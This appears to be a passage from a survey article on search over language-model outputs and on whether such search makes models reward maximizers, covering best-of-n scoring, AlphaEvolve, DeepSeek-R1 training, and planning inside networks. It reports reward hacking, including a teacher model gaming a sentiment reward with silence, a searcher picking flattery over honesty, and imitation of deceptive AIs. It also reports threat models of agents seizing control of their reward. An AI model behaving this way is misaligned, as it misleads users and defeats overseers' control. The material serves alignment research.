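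The visible tests are a check from outside the model, similar to the execution results that made scorers more accurate on database queries. Anthropic did not report separate figures for the tests and the scoring model. It also did not report the number of attempts or how it trained the scorer, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the search moved the outputs from the base distribution.

Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, called the presentation "arguably misleading" because users could not get the version that produced the higher scores. Anthropic had been open about the general method since the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A passage Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* lists three ways to choose among independent lines of thought: a majority vote, a second copy of the model that checks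 the work, or a learned scoring function.

### Deep Think

Google sells search over a model's outputs as Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro for subscribers to its most expensive plan. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), the mode generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and can revise or combine them before it settles on an answer. Google used new reinforcement learning methods to encourage this longer reasoning. A variant that takes hours on a problem reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the subscriber version reached bronze level in Google's internal tests.

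Google did not say how many ideas the system generates or what selects among them. The description suggests that a program runs several lines of thought and that the model has been trained to use them. If the system can combine ideas, the limit on best-of-n no longer applies, because that limit holds only when the program returns one of the model's drafts unchanged. An answer assembled from several drafts may be one that the model would almost never write in a single attempt.

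### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for computer programs and has the most explicit score of any system in this group. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes it as pairing Gemini models, which propose code, with automated evaluators that check and score it. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically also provides the evaluator, a "fitness function" that scores each program.

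The search then runs in a loop. The system puts some of the better programs from its database into a prompt, and the language model writes modified versions. The system compiles these, runs the evaluator on them and ranks them by score. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked programs that also work correctly go back into the database, where they can be starting points for the next round.

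If AlphaEvolve always kept only the single best program, its database would fill with near copies. It uses two older techniques to prevent this. An island model develops several populations separately. MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits such as length and complexity and keeps a good one of each type, so a short program survives even if a long one scores higher.

AlphaEvolve conditions a language model on programs that scored well by putting them in its prompt, and an evaluator then selects among the programs the model writes. Because the winners go back into the prompt, the shifts from each round accumulate, as they do when a program selects at every step of generating a text. The limit for a single round of best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to the result after many rounds. AlphaEvolve also uses the same score throughout the run, which makes it closer to the standard picture of a maximizer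 than a reranker is, since a reranker grades one answer and stops.

An evaluator can measure a quantity exactly and still omit part of what the user wants, and a search can exploit that omission. If an engineer wants a faster sorting routine and measures only running time, a program that returns the list unsorted will finish first. If the engineer adds a correctness check but runs it only on lists of ten numbers, the search may settle on a program that fails on longer lists. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts put in significant effort over many months to discover the hidden constraints and reward landscapes that led the system to valid solutions.

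Google Cloud has offered AlphaEvolve to customers in a private preview and tells them to define the "ground truth" evaluator themselves. Google DeepMind reports in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that algorithms from its system now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

### Search and judging on ARC-AGI-2

The fullest public record of a large search comes from Johan Land, an independent researcher who built a system for ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, and published its code, prompts and judges' transcripts. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles, which led the benchmark's verified leaderboard in February 2026. The next system scored 54.2%.

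The system generates up to 29 candidate solutions per puzzle using models from three companies. Eight come from reasoning about the grids as text, ten from working with a picture of them, and eleven from writing a program that transforms one grid into the other. If the first eight agree strongly, the search stops. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each receive the reasoning behind all the candidates in a single prompt and pick the two most likely solutions. Each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one. The system submits the two grids with the most points, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

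Land could not inspect the semi-private run, so his breakdown uses the public puzzles, which contain 167 test grids.

| How the system picks its two guesses | Grids solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two most common answers | 120 | 71.9% |
| Judges, choosing only among the candidates | 127 | 76.0% |
| Judges, also allowed to combine candidates | 128 | 76.6% |
| A perfect choice among the candidates | 144 | 86.2% |

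The best single-model comparison is GPT-5.2 at the same reasoning setting, which scored 52.9% on the semi-private puzzles at $1.90 per puzzle, compared with $38.99 per puzzle for Land's system. If the two sets of puzzles are about equally hard, as the benchmark's designers intended, most of the 20-point gain came from drawing many varied candidates and counting them. The judges added about four points. Land tuned the system on the public puzzles, so its scores on them may be slightly inflated. He could not afford to rerun the whole system with parts removed.

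The judges sometimes helped when the majority was wrong. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid and 8 on another, while a single candidate had the right one. A judge found that the candidates differed only in how they treated the edge of the grid, which the examples left open, and used the two guesses to cover both readings. On another puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downwards and the test added walls that blocked it. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges discarded them as outliers. In 17 cases the system had a correct grid among its candidates but submitted others.

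One solved grid matched none of the 29 candidates because a judge had assembled it from parts of several wrong answers. Here too, the output was outside the set of drafts, so the limit on best-of-n did not apply.

Land expected the lead to be temporary, noting that newer single models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. Training soon took single models past 72.9%, the score that search had reached at about twenty times the price.

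### Search inside a single chain of text

Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 often make several attempts at a problem in the chain of thought they write before they answer. On the earlier puzzle of making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, a reasoning model might write that 9 − 4 = 5 leaves 5, 10 and 13, try a few combinations, and find that none gives 24. It might then write "wait", return to the original numbers, and try 13 − 9 = 4. That leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 gives 24. The model would end by checking that it had used every number once.

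Tree of Thoughts needs an outside program to coordinate proposing a step, checking it and deciding whether to go back. A reasoning model does all three through next-token prediction. Its abandoned attempts stay in the text, so later attempts can draw on them, which is not possible with independent samples.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published the most detailed account of how such behaviour arises, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a base model trained on next-token prediction and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first showing it worked examples. For each question the program drew 16 outputs. Simple rules gave a reward if the final answer was right, or if the code passed its tests, and a further reward for the correct format. Each output then received an advantage,

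$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

and training made outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1, each right output gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The reward ignores the reasoning. If outputs that double back reach the right answer more often, training makes doubling back more common.

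The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem. DeepSeek counted ten reflective words in its outputs, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as a new strategy emerging, but a longer output limit could also explain the timing. At step 8,200 the company doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it credits that change with a jump in both length and accuracy. Word counts also cannot show whether the model changed its answer after writing "wait".

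The model might instead have picked up the habit from published outputs of o1. To test this, DeepSeek repeated the training on a small mathematics model released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-following version, so reinforcement learning can produce at least some of the gain without examples to copy.

Whether this internal search beats an outside one depends on which outside search it is compared with. On 366 competition problems from 2024, the finished R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, ranging from fewer than 7,000 on easy problems to more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. DeepSeek found that taking a vote among 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved the results, even though those answers together used more tokens than one R1 answer. However, a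 vote is a weak form of search, and DeepSeek did not test GPT-4o with a trained verifier.

R1 and GPT-4o are also different models, so DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison. It shares a base model with R1 but did not go through the reasoning training, and it scored 39.2% on the AIME against R1's 79.8%. Some of that 40-point difference may come from better individual steps rather than from trying more approaches, and DeepSeek did not measure the two effects separately. Explicit search improved R1's results further. A vote among its own answers raised its score to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 answers was right on 90.0% of the problems.

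### DeepSeek's attempt at Monte Carlo tree search

DeepSeek had first tried to build the search explicitly, with a method modeled on AlphaZero. It reports the attempt as a failure but cautions that others may succeed. The team prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that a program could split an answer into parts and branch from them. A value model trained beforehand guided Monte Carlo tree search towards answers. The team then trained both the language model and the value model on the questions and the answers the search found, and planned to repeat the cycle.

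Two problems stopped DeepSeek's attempt to improve a language model repeatedly through tree search. First, a step of text can continue in far more ways than a chess position, which has a few dozen legal moves. The team limited how often the search could extend each step, and the search then sometimes got stuck on mediocre answers. Second, DeepSeek found it inherently difficult to train a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning. The value model guides every step of the search, and the cycle needs it to improve along with the language model, as AlphaGo's did. DeepSeek concluded that tree search can improve answers at run time when a good value model already exists, but that repeated improvement through self-search remains a significant challenge. It gave no scores for the attempt.

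DeepSeek also gave up on process reward models, which grade each reasoning step during training. Nobody had a general definition of a step, automatic grading of steps was unreliable, and DeepSeek considered reward hacking inevitable. It still considered these models useful for reranking finished answers, but thought their benefits during training did not justify the computation.

R1's success with a reward on final answers alone explains the choice of that method over tree search. Checking a final answer against a known solution is easy, and reinforcement learning can work from that check alone, while tree search needs a reliable judgment of every half-finished answer. R1's success does not show that explicit tree search cannot work on text, because the project's attempt at it covered one design at an early stage.

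### Lookahead within one pass of a network

A chain of thought is written out as text, but a network may also look ahead while it computes a single output, in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Interpretability researchers have tested for this by reading activations and by changing them to see what happens.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines this network with tree search. They removed the search and examined how the network picks a move in one pass. The network keeps separate activations for every square of the board, so they could replace the activations of one square and measure the effect on the chosen move. In selected puzzle positions, the effect was unusually large for the square of the player's best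 move two turns ahead. A probe, a small model trained to read information out of the activations, predicted that later move with 92% accuracy in positions with one clearly best line.

The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. The experiment covers positions with a single best line, so it does not show that the network compares and scores several lines, as a search would. The result is also less surprising because Leela's network is trained to imitate the choices of its own tree search.

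In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Two studies examined a network that learned the game through ordinary reinforcement learning, without a search program or a supplied model of the game. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, found that the network solved more levels when they gave it extra computing steps before its first move. It had also learned to walk in circles in difficult levels, which gave it more computing steps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the network would later push a box. The recovered plans grew both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the team wrote a different plan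 into the activations, the network's behaviour changed accordingly.

This is the strongest evidence for planning inside a network, since it combines readable plans, a causal test and better results with more computation. But it covers only one network, with about 1.3 million parameters, playing one game in which a plan is easy to define square by square. Language models have no board on which researchers could look for plans.

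*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined a small case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers' method replaces parts of the network with features that each tend to respond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a different line ending in "green".

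The model thus chose an ending for the line and wrote towards it. This is compatible with next-token training, because predicting a poem's next word well depends on where the line is going. Two possible endings were active together, as in a search over two candidates, but the experiment did not identify any process that compared them. The plan covered one line. The method also gives an incomplete picture of the network, and the team reported that it produced satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

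### What an engineer can read or switch off

When search runs as a separate program, whoever runs it can inspect and change each part. If an engineer at Anthropic sets the number of attempts to one, the Claude models return to their lower scores. A user of AlphaEvolve can read every rating and rewrite the evaluator. Land's transcripts show why a judge rejected a particular grid.

R1 has no such parts at run time. The rule that compared answers with known solutions ran only in training, and no scorer runs when a user asks a question. R1 also has no list of candidates and no code that decides when to give up on an approach. Training included a KL penalty, which in other systems limits how far a model moves from its starting point. But DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so over 10,400 steps the penalty limited how fast the model changed but not how far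 it could move in total.

A faulty scorer can also affect a model after the scorer is removed, because training has already changed the model's parameters. When DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek limited such rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's second round of reinforcement learning.

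The remaining controls are coarser. A developer can cap the length of the reasoning, and o3's settings do something similar. People can also read the chain of thought if the developer shows it, but OpenAI hides o1's, and Anthropic said it summarizes about the longest 5% of Claude 4's. The text reveals only the search that takes place in it, and in the rhyme experiment researchers found that the model had a plan before it had written a word of it. Researchers could edit the Sokoban network's plan only after locating it, and that network is about 500,000 times smaller than R1.

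A model can also acquire learned search from another model through ordinary prediction. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 samples from R1, using the usual next-token objective and no reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then scored 28.9% on the AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 72.6%, while one of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. The R1 samples were full of attempts, checks and reversals, so these are now part of the smaller models' base distribution.

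## Arguments over whether a model with search is a reward maximizer

Researchers who agree on how conditioning and search work still disagree about what kind of system they produce. Some argue that a conditioned predictor has no goal, others argue that search gives it one, and others argue that conditioning and maximizing are the same procedure described in two ways. Much of the debate is in essays and online posts that report no experiments, but measurements on planners, language models and reward models are relevant to several of the premises.

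### Likelihood instead of optimality

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post written under Evan Hubinger's guidance, argues that a conditioned model is not a maximizer. Training on prediction teaches a model which states of the world are likely. A prompt acts as a condition, and the model favours the likelier worlds among those that fit it. If someone asks for a lot of paperclips, the model writes a story about a person buying a lot of paperclips from a shop. A paperclip maximizer would look for the action that produced the most paperclips, however unusual.

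This argument depends on whether the system explicitly scores its outputs. A conditioned model doesn't, so it has no score to maximize. The Decision Transformer supports this view, since it plays at a mediocre level when conditioned on a mediocre return.

However, likelihood only ranks the worlds that meet the request, and a demanding request rules out most ordinary ones. If the prompt describes a billion paperclips arriving overnight, even the most likely world that fits is strange, because no shop could supply them. At the extreme, conditioning on a property that only the highest-scoring output has gives the same result as maximizing the score.

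The post illustrates a related problem with a story about time travel. A man arranges to receive a slip of paper from his future self. He plans to send it back unchanged if it has the correct password, and to alter it first if it doesn't. The plan is meant to make the correct password the only consistent message, but a slip that reads "Do not mess with time" is also consistent if it scares him into sending back the same words. A model can likewise satisfy a request in a way nobody intended, if that way is more likely than the intended one.

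### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of a language model, but they describe a major danger. As AI systems improve, a prompt that asks for extraordinary output makes the model more likely to imitate an AI. An exceptionally strong chess game, for example, most likely came from two exceptional players in 1990 but from a computer by 2022. If the imitated AI is one that deceives people, the model will predict what a deceptive AI would write. This can happen even if the training data contains nothing written by such an AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to its existence.

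Prompting a model for a document becomes more dangerous as honest researchers become less likely to write that document. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden, hostile AI that could fake any document. If a user prompts the model with the opening of a document that honest researchers would write with a probability of 1 in 10, Bayes' rule gives about a 1% chance that the hostile AI is the author. If honest researchers would write the document with a probability of only 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 99%.

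A prompt can describe a world in which AI development has stalled, for example after a disaster that destroys chip factories. This lowers the probability of future AIs but not of one that may already exist. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning is safe only for work that people could plausibly produce.

In one example they give, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote a short article on the future of AI and ended it by stating that an AI writer had written it. They caution that the model's further training may have biased it towards such statements.

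Search can increase the risk of getting text that imitates a deceptive AI. If each independent draw has a probability $p$ of imitating one, a user can expect one such text in about $1/p$ draws. Extra draws add no risk if the model assigns probability 0 or 1 to the existence of such AIs, because then either all of the texts imitate one or none do.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers best-of-n sampling from a model prompted to write as a good and capable person. A single sample is about as safe and about as limited as such a person. The best of many samples might represent the work of a brilliant biologist on the best day of her life, or the work of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The post concludes that selecting among samples makes the output more powerful only by making it more dangerous.

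That conclusion depends on the scorer. If a program checks mathematical proofs and rejects every invalid one, selection makes rare valid proofs more likely and manipulative essays less likely. Hubinger and colleagues considered this safeguard but doubted it would help much, because almost none of the work people want from a powerful AI can be checked formally. When a person or a reward model does the scoring, a persuasive deception may well score highest. The risk then depends on how far selection can move the output from the base distribution.

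*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* adds a problem that arises when predictions influence events. If investors buy whatever the model expects to rise, its forecast comes true whichever stock it names. The model might choose among such forecasts by likelihood, which would keep it close to ordinary behaviour, or it might calculate which forecast would make itself true, in which case likelihood would no longer restrain it. Training only on existing text gives the model no benefit from influencing the future, but it also rules out training on people's feedback.

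### Tree search over a raw language model

*Proposal*, an online post about replacing human-feedback training with Monte Carlo tree search, deliberately tries to build a maximizer. Its author finds it hard to tell what goal a model has after human-feedback training, and thinks a system that visibly maximizes a score would be easier to study.

The construction starts with a language model trained only on prediction. The system talks with a person, who gives it a score at the end, which it tries to maximize. It plans by searching over codes for possible conversations instead of over the words themselves. The codes come from arithmetic coding, a compression method that gives likely text a short code and unlikely text a long one. A reply with a probability of 1 in 8 takes about 3 binary digits, and one with a probability of 1 in a trillion takes about 40.

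In the search, the system chooses the digits of its own messages and draws the digits of the person's replies at random. Decoding random digits produces text with the probabilities the model assigns to it, so the simulated replies are samples from the model's predictions of what the person would write. The model also predicts the final score. Sensible messages have short codes, so the search finds them early.

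Suppose half of the simulated people would give a blunt answer 9 points and the other half would give it 3, while all of them would give a flattering answer 7. The averages are 6 and 7, so the search would choose the flattering answer.

The design resembles the expected-reward maximizer on all four questions. It has an explicit score, it averages over what the person may say, it pursues the same score through the whole conversation, and its distance from the base distribution depends only on the search budget. Each digit the system chooses instead of drawing at random can double the probability of the text that follows, so forty chosen digits can make a one-in-a-trillion message certain. The author compares the system to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In this comparison, the language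 model replaces AIXI's predictions and tree search replaces its exact maximization.

One reader objected that a working version would be very dangerous. Another replied that it would only navigate text, and a third answered that text had been enough to produce GPT-3. A further comment was that human-feedback training already does much the same thing, because it teaches a model to steer text towards reward by choosing improbable text, within a limit.

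During planning, the system maximizes the language model's prediction of the person's score, which can be wrong. This weakens the claim that the goal is easy to understand. Experiments with reward models suggest that a long search would find conversations in which the simulated person is far more pleased than a real one would be. The author also warns that if the text promises a reward from powerful aliens, the model will probably attribute the promise to the program it is running on, with unpredictable results. The post reports no experiments. DeepSeek's failed attempt at tree search over text suggests that estimating the value of an unfinished conversation would be the hardest part to build.

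### Whether maximizing and conditioning are the same

Some participants in the debate deny that there are two different procedures. They point out that exponential tilting, $Q(y)\propto P(y)e^{u(y)}$, maximizes average utility $u$ minus the KL divergence from the model's distribution $P$. Conditioning on a property is the limiting case in which $e^{u}$ is 1 for outputs with the property and 0 for others. On this view, a conditioned model is a maximizer that is penalized for unusual behaviour, and warnings about maximizers apply to it.

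Opponents reply that this maximum is over distributions, whereas a search for the best output returns a single text. The difference shows when the KL divergence is written as two terms:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_y Q(y)\log Q(y)-\sum_y Q(y)\log P(y).$$

The first term penalizes a lack of variety, since it is largest when $Q$ always returns the same text, and the second penalizes unlikely outputs. A search that scores each output by $u(y)+\log P(y)$ keeps only the second penalty, and the output it selects can look nothing like a sample from $Q$.

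Suppose someone wants a 600-token essay in praise of a company. Reranking five drafts with a classifier that measures positive sentiment should produce a readable essay. Searching all possible texts for the highest sum of sentiment and log-probability might return the word "good" 600 times. If each token of a natural essay has a probability of about 0.2, the whole essay has a probability of about $10^{-419}$. A model might start repeating a word only once in a billion attempts, but after ten repetitions it may give each further repetition a probability of 0.99. The repetitive text then has a probability of about $3\times10^{-12}$, which makes it more probable than any particular natural essay by a factor of more than $10^{400}$. Ordinary sampling almost never produces it because there are so many natural essays that together they account for nearly all the probability.

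An accurate model can have the same problem. If one in a thousand replies in the training data is blank by mistake, and no other reply appears as often, a blank reply is the model's most likely single output.

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* gives a similar contrast with pictures. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, but a model trained on captioned images and conditioned on the caption "cat" produces a normal picture.

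One can also describe any procedure as a search by giving a score of 1 to whatever it returns and 0 to everything else. Describing a procedure this way does not make warnings about maximizers relevant to it.

This dispute depends on how far selection can move outputs from the base distribution. Searching over a few dozen drafts is close enough to tilting that it can accurately be described as conditioning, but a very large search is not. The two sides also disagree about what happens when the condition is extremely improbable. One side expects nonsense, because the search finds errors in the scorer, and the other thinks a capable system could achieve real effects. The gold-model experiments show the first outcome for learned reward models, but AlphaEvolve, whose evaluators run the programs they score, has produced algorithms that Google uses.

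Hubinger and colleagues consider it an open question whether training on human feedback produces a conditioned predictor or an agent. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is a Bayesian update of the original model, with the reward acting as the evidence. Without the penalty, the update is infinitely strong. Some rewards correspond to a clear condition, such as a reward of 1 when a cat is in the camera frame. A reward for beauty is ambiguous, because the model might come to describe a more beautiful world or to imitate someone who flatters the rater.

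### Staying close to an imitator

Another defence of search is that the base distribution keeps it safe even though it pursues reward. If the model imitates people who would never cause a disaster, and a limit on KL divergence keeps the search system close to the model, the system should not cause one either.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this fails because the model only approximates the people. Training makes $D(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})$ small, so the model gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it can still give some probability to things they never do. If people never press a certain button and the model presses it 0.5% of the time, the divergence of the people from the model is only 0.005 nats. A system that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence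 from the people.

Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave. It gives each hypothesis a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. For any hypothesis, there is a second one that matches it until some event $E$ that has never happened before, and then acts to get nearly the highest possible utility. The second program is longer by at most

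$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d.$$

Here $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that describes it, $U$ is the utility function, $v$ is the program's target utility, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant for the length of the code that searches for a good policy.

Until $E$ happens, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. When $E$ happens, the imitator assigns a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to utility-seeking behaviour. An optimizing system can switch to this behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about $\Delta$ bits, most of which comes at the moment of the switch. If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the probability is about one in a million and the divergence is about 14 nats. The result is dangerous only if behaviour with nearly the highest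 utility is bad. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible, because an agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it.

More training data barely helps. It raises $K(E)$ because the events that remain unprecedented are more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

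They then tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. After each reply from the student, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. They first tried the usual constant KL penalty per token, but it was too weak to matter once the teacher found a strategy with a high reward. They then set a fixed limit on the teacher's total KL over each 256-token conversation.

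With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The students then sent empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which the model itself predicted more of them. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of its budget on the same switch and succeeded only part of the time.

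A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour found in about one in 22,000 of the model's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher in even one of 22,000 real teaching conversations repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the trained teacher's behaviour had diverged further from human behaviour than from the model's. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time.

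The experiment supports the claim that a system can easily switch an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not test the claim that nearly optimal behaviour is simple, because silence was simple for other reasons. The ideal imitator is also very different from any real network, and the resulting behaviour was rude but not catastrophic. The team discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the teacher in that run had not learned to get much reward.

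For search, the total KL divergence matters most. Reranking needs about 60,000 complete conversations to reach 10 nats, whereas choosing among five candidates at every step can reach it within 13 steps. Reranking a few drafts therefore stays well below the KL levels that caused trouble, but a long stepwise search does not.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which considers the most plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 1, and action B probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0. The imitator gives A 0.7 and B 0, and it asks a person for help in the remaining 30% of cases. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, so limiting KL divergence from the imitator also limits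 KL divergence from the people. Requests for help become rare over time. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend substituting a group of ordinary models where a catastrophe is possible.

Two of the four researchers, Cohen and Hutter, have since defended imitation without reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction. Most of these arguments describe a subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour. Their defence is compatible with the theorem, because an imitator that assigns reward-seeking a probability of one in a million shows it about once in a million times, while an optimizer can make it happen every time.

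A comment on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post about artificial superintelligence, describes a more optimistic view. The commenter expects optimists to argue that a language model trained by reinforcement learning could plan for consequences and still keep human-like goals, because it began as an imitation of humans. The commenter attributes the disagreement to different expectations about how language models will improve. The silent teacher is slight evidence against the optimists, since it gave up a human habit as soon as the reward favoured it.

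Both the defence and the reply depend on the distance from the base distribution, and the theorem requires measuring that distance from the people the model imitates. How long the objective persists also matters, because a system has more chances to meet an unprecedented event in a longer run.

### Repeated conditioning

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* examines a conditioned model that keeps learning after it begins to act. Engineers first train it on records of people doing the task, then add the model's own runs to the training data, so later versions imitate a mixture of people and earlier versions of the model. The post presents this as a possible way to improve on human performance without losing the safety of imitation. If nobody in the records ever broke a vase, the model is unlikely to break one, even if the reward ignores vases. New habits should also spread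 slowly, because the model at first gives them low probability, and this would give people time to discourage the bad ones.

The outcome depends on how the engineers choose the target return. The post informally ranks three options by how aggressive they are. Simple calculations show how each behaves over several rounds, assuming the model fits its data perfectly and each round's runs replace the old data.

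The most cautious option is a fixed target, which the post compares to an agent that settles for "good enough". The comparison is correct when actions have fixed results, because every run reaches the target after one round and further rounds change nothing. When results are random, a fixed target can turn the system into a maximizer of the probability of reaching that target. In Russo's example, repeated conditioning on success came closer to the best possible success rate with every round.

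The author prefers to aim for the top 5% of returns seen so far, which makes the system a quantilizer. Each round can make a run 20 times as likely, and these factors multiply, so three rounds can make it 8,000 times as likely (about 9 nats).

With the third option, the model weights runs by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. It can do this by drawing a return with probability proportional to $P(r)e^{r}$ and then conditioning on that return. One round gives the same distribution as ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. After $k$ rounds the distribution is proportional to $P(y)e^{k\,r(y)}$, which is the same weighting at a temperature of $1/k$. The author considers a single round close to an optimizer, and more rounds bring the model steadily closer to choosing only the best run.

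The post suggests that keeping a fixed share of human runs in the data, such as half, might prevent the drift. If the target remains the top 5% of the combined data, this slows the drift but does not prevent it. Nearly all of that 5% will be the model's own runs from the previous round, so each round still selects among them. After three rounds the factor is about 2,100 instead of 8,000. Setting the target from the human runs alone would hold the factor at 20.

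The drift depends on whether one objective persists from round to round, since a new reward in each round would pull the model in different directions. DeepSeek's training of R1 met this condition because the reward for correct answers stayed the same while the reference point of the KL penalty moved with the model. Hubinger and colleagues add that training a model on its own outputs makes it more likely to predict AIs instead of people.

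The post also warns that harmful and harmless behaviour may be so similar in probability that harm appears suddenly. One proposed test uses a simulated gardener that can earn full reward by putting a bucket over its head so that it can't see the dry plants. The test would check whether this trick spreads slowly enough for people to catch it. The post describes this and other experiments but reports no results.

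### Redirecting a search inside the model

A model might also contain its own search. Some alignment researchers see this as an opportunity, because engineers could then find the goal given to the search and replace it with a better one.

The plan works only if training produces a general search procedure inside the network, the procedure takes its goal as a separate input, researchers can find that input with interpretability tools, and someone can express a good goal in terms of the model's own concepts. Supporters expect the first two conditions to hold because hard problems break into smaller ones, and a network that can apply the same search to each of them needs a procedure that accepts many goals. They also point out that people can pursue almost any task they are given, from finding housing for thirteen guests to shipping books by Christmas.

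Critics reply that search takes more computation than learned rules of thumb, so training will favour the rules. A network might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of its skill would lie in proposing good ones, and changing the goal would not change the proposals. The estimates that guide a search such as A* are also specific to a particular goal, so a new goal would need new estimates.

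Supporters answer that a network could generate its own estimates. In a maze, for example, it could ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance, which is a useful estimate for any pair of points. They add that even modest selection is valuable if the network can rate plans accurately. If plan quality is normally distributed, the best of ten plans is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above.

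Whether the plan can work depends on whether the network contains an explicit score, and there is little evidence about this from inside networks. Researchers changed the plans of a Sokoban network and the planned rhyme of a Claude model, and both models' behaviour changed to match. But they edited plans the models had already chosen, and did not find a goal that could direct a general search.

Searches that run outside the model offer some evidence on the critics' point about proposals, because engineers can replace the scorer without changing the generator. In the Game of 24, switching to a weaker generator lowered the success rate far more than switching to a weaker scorer. If internal searches behave similarly, a new goal would change which plan the search chooses, but the network's earlier training would still determine most of the plans it could generate.
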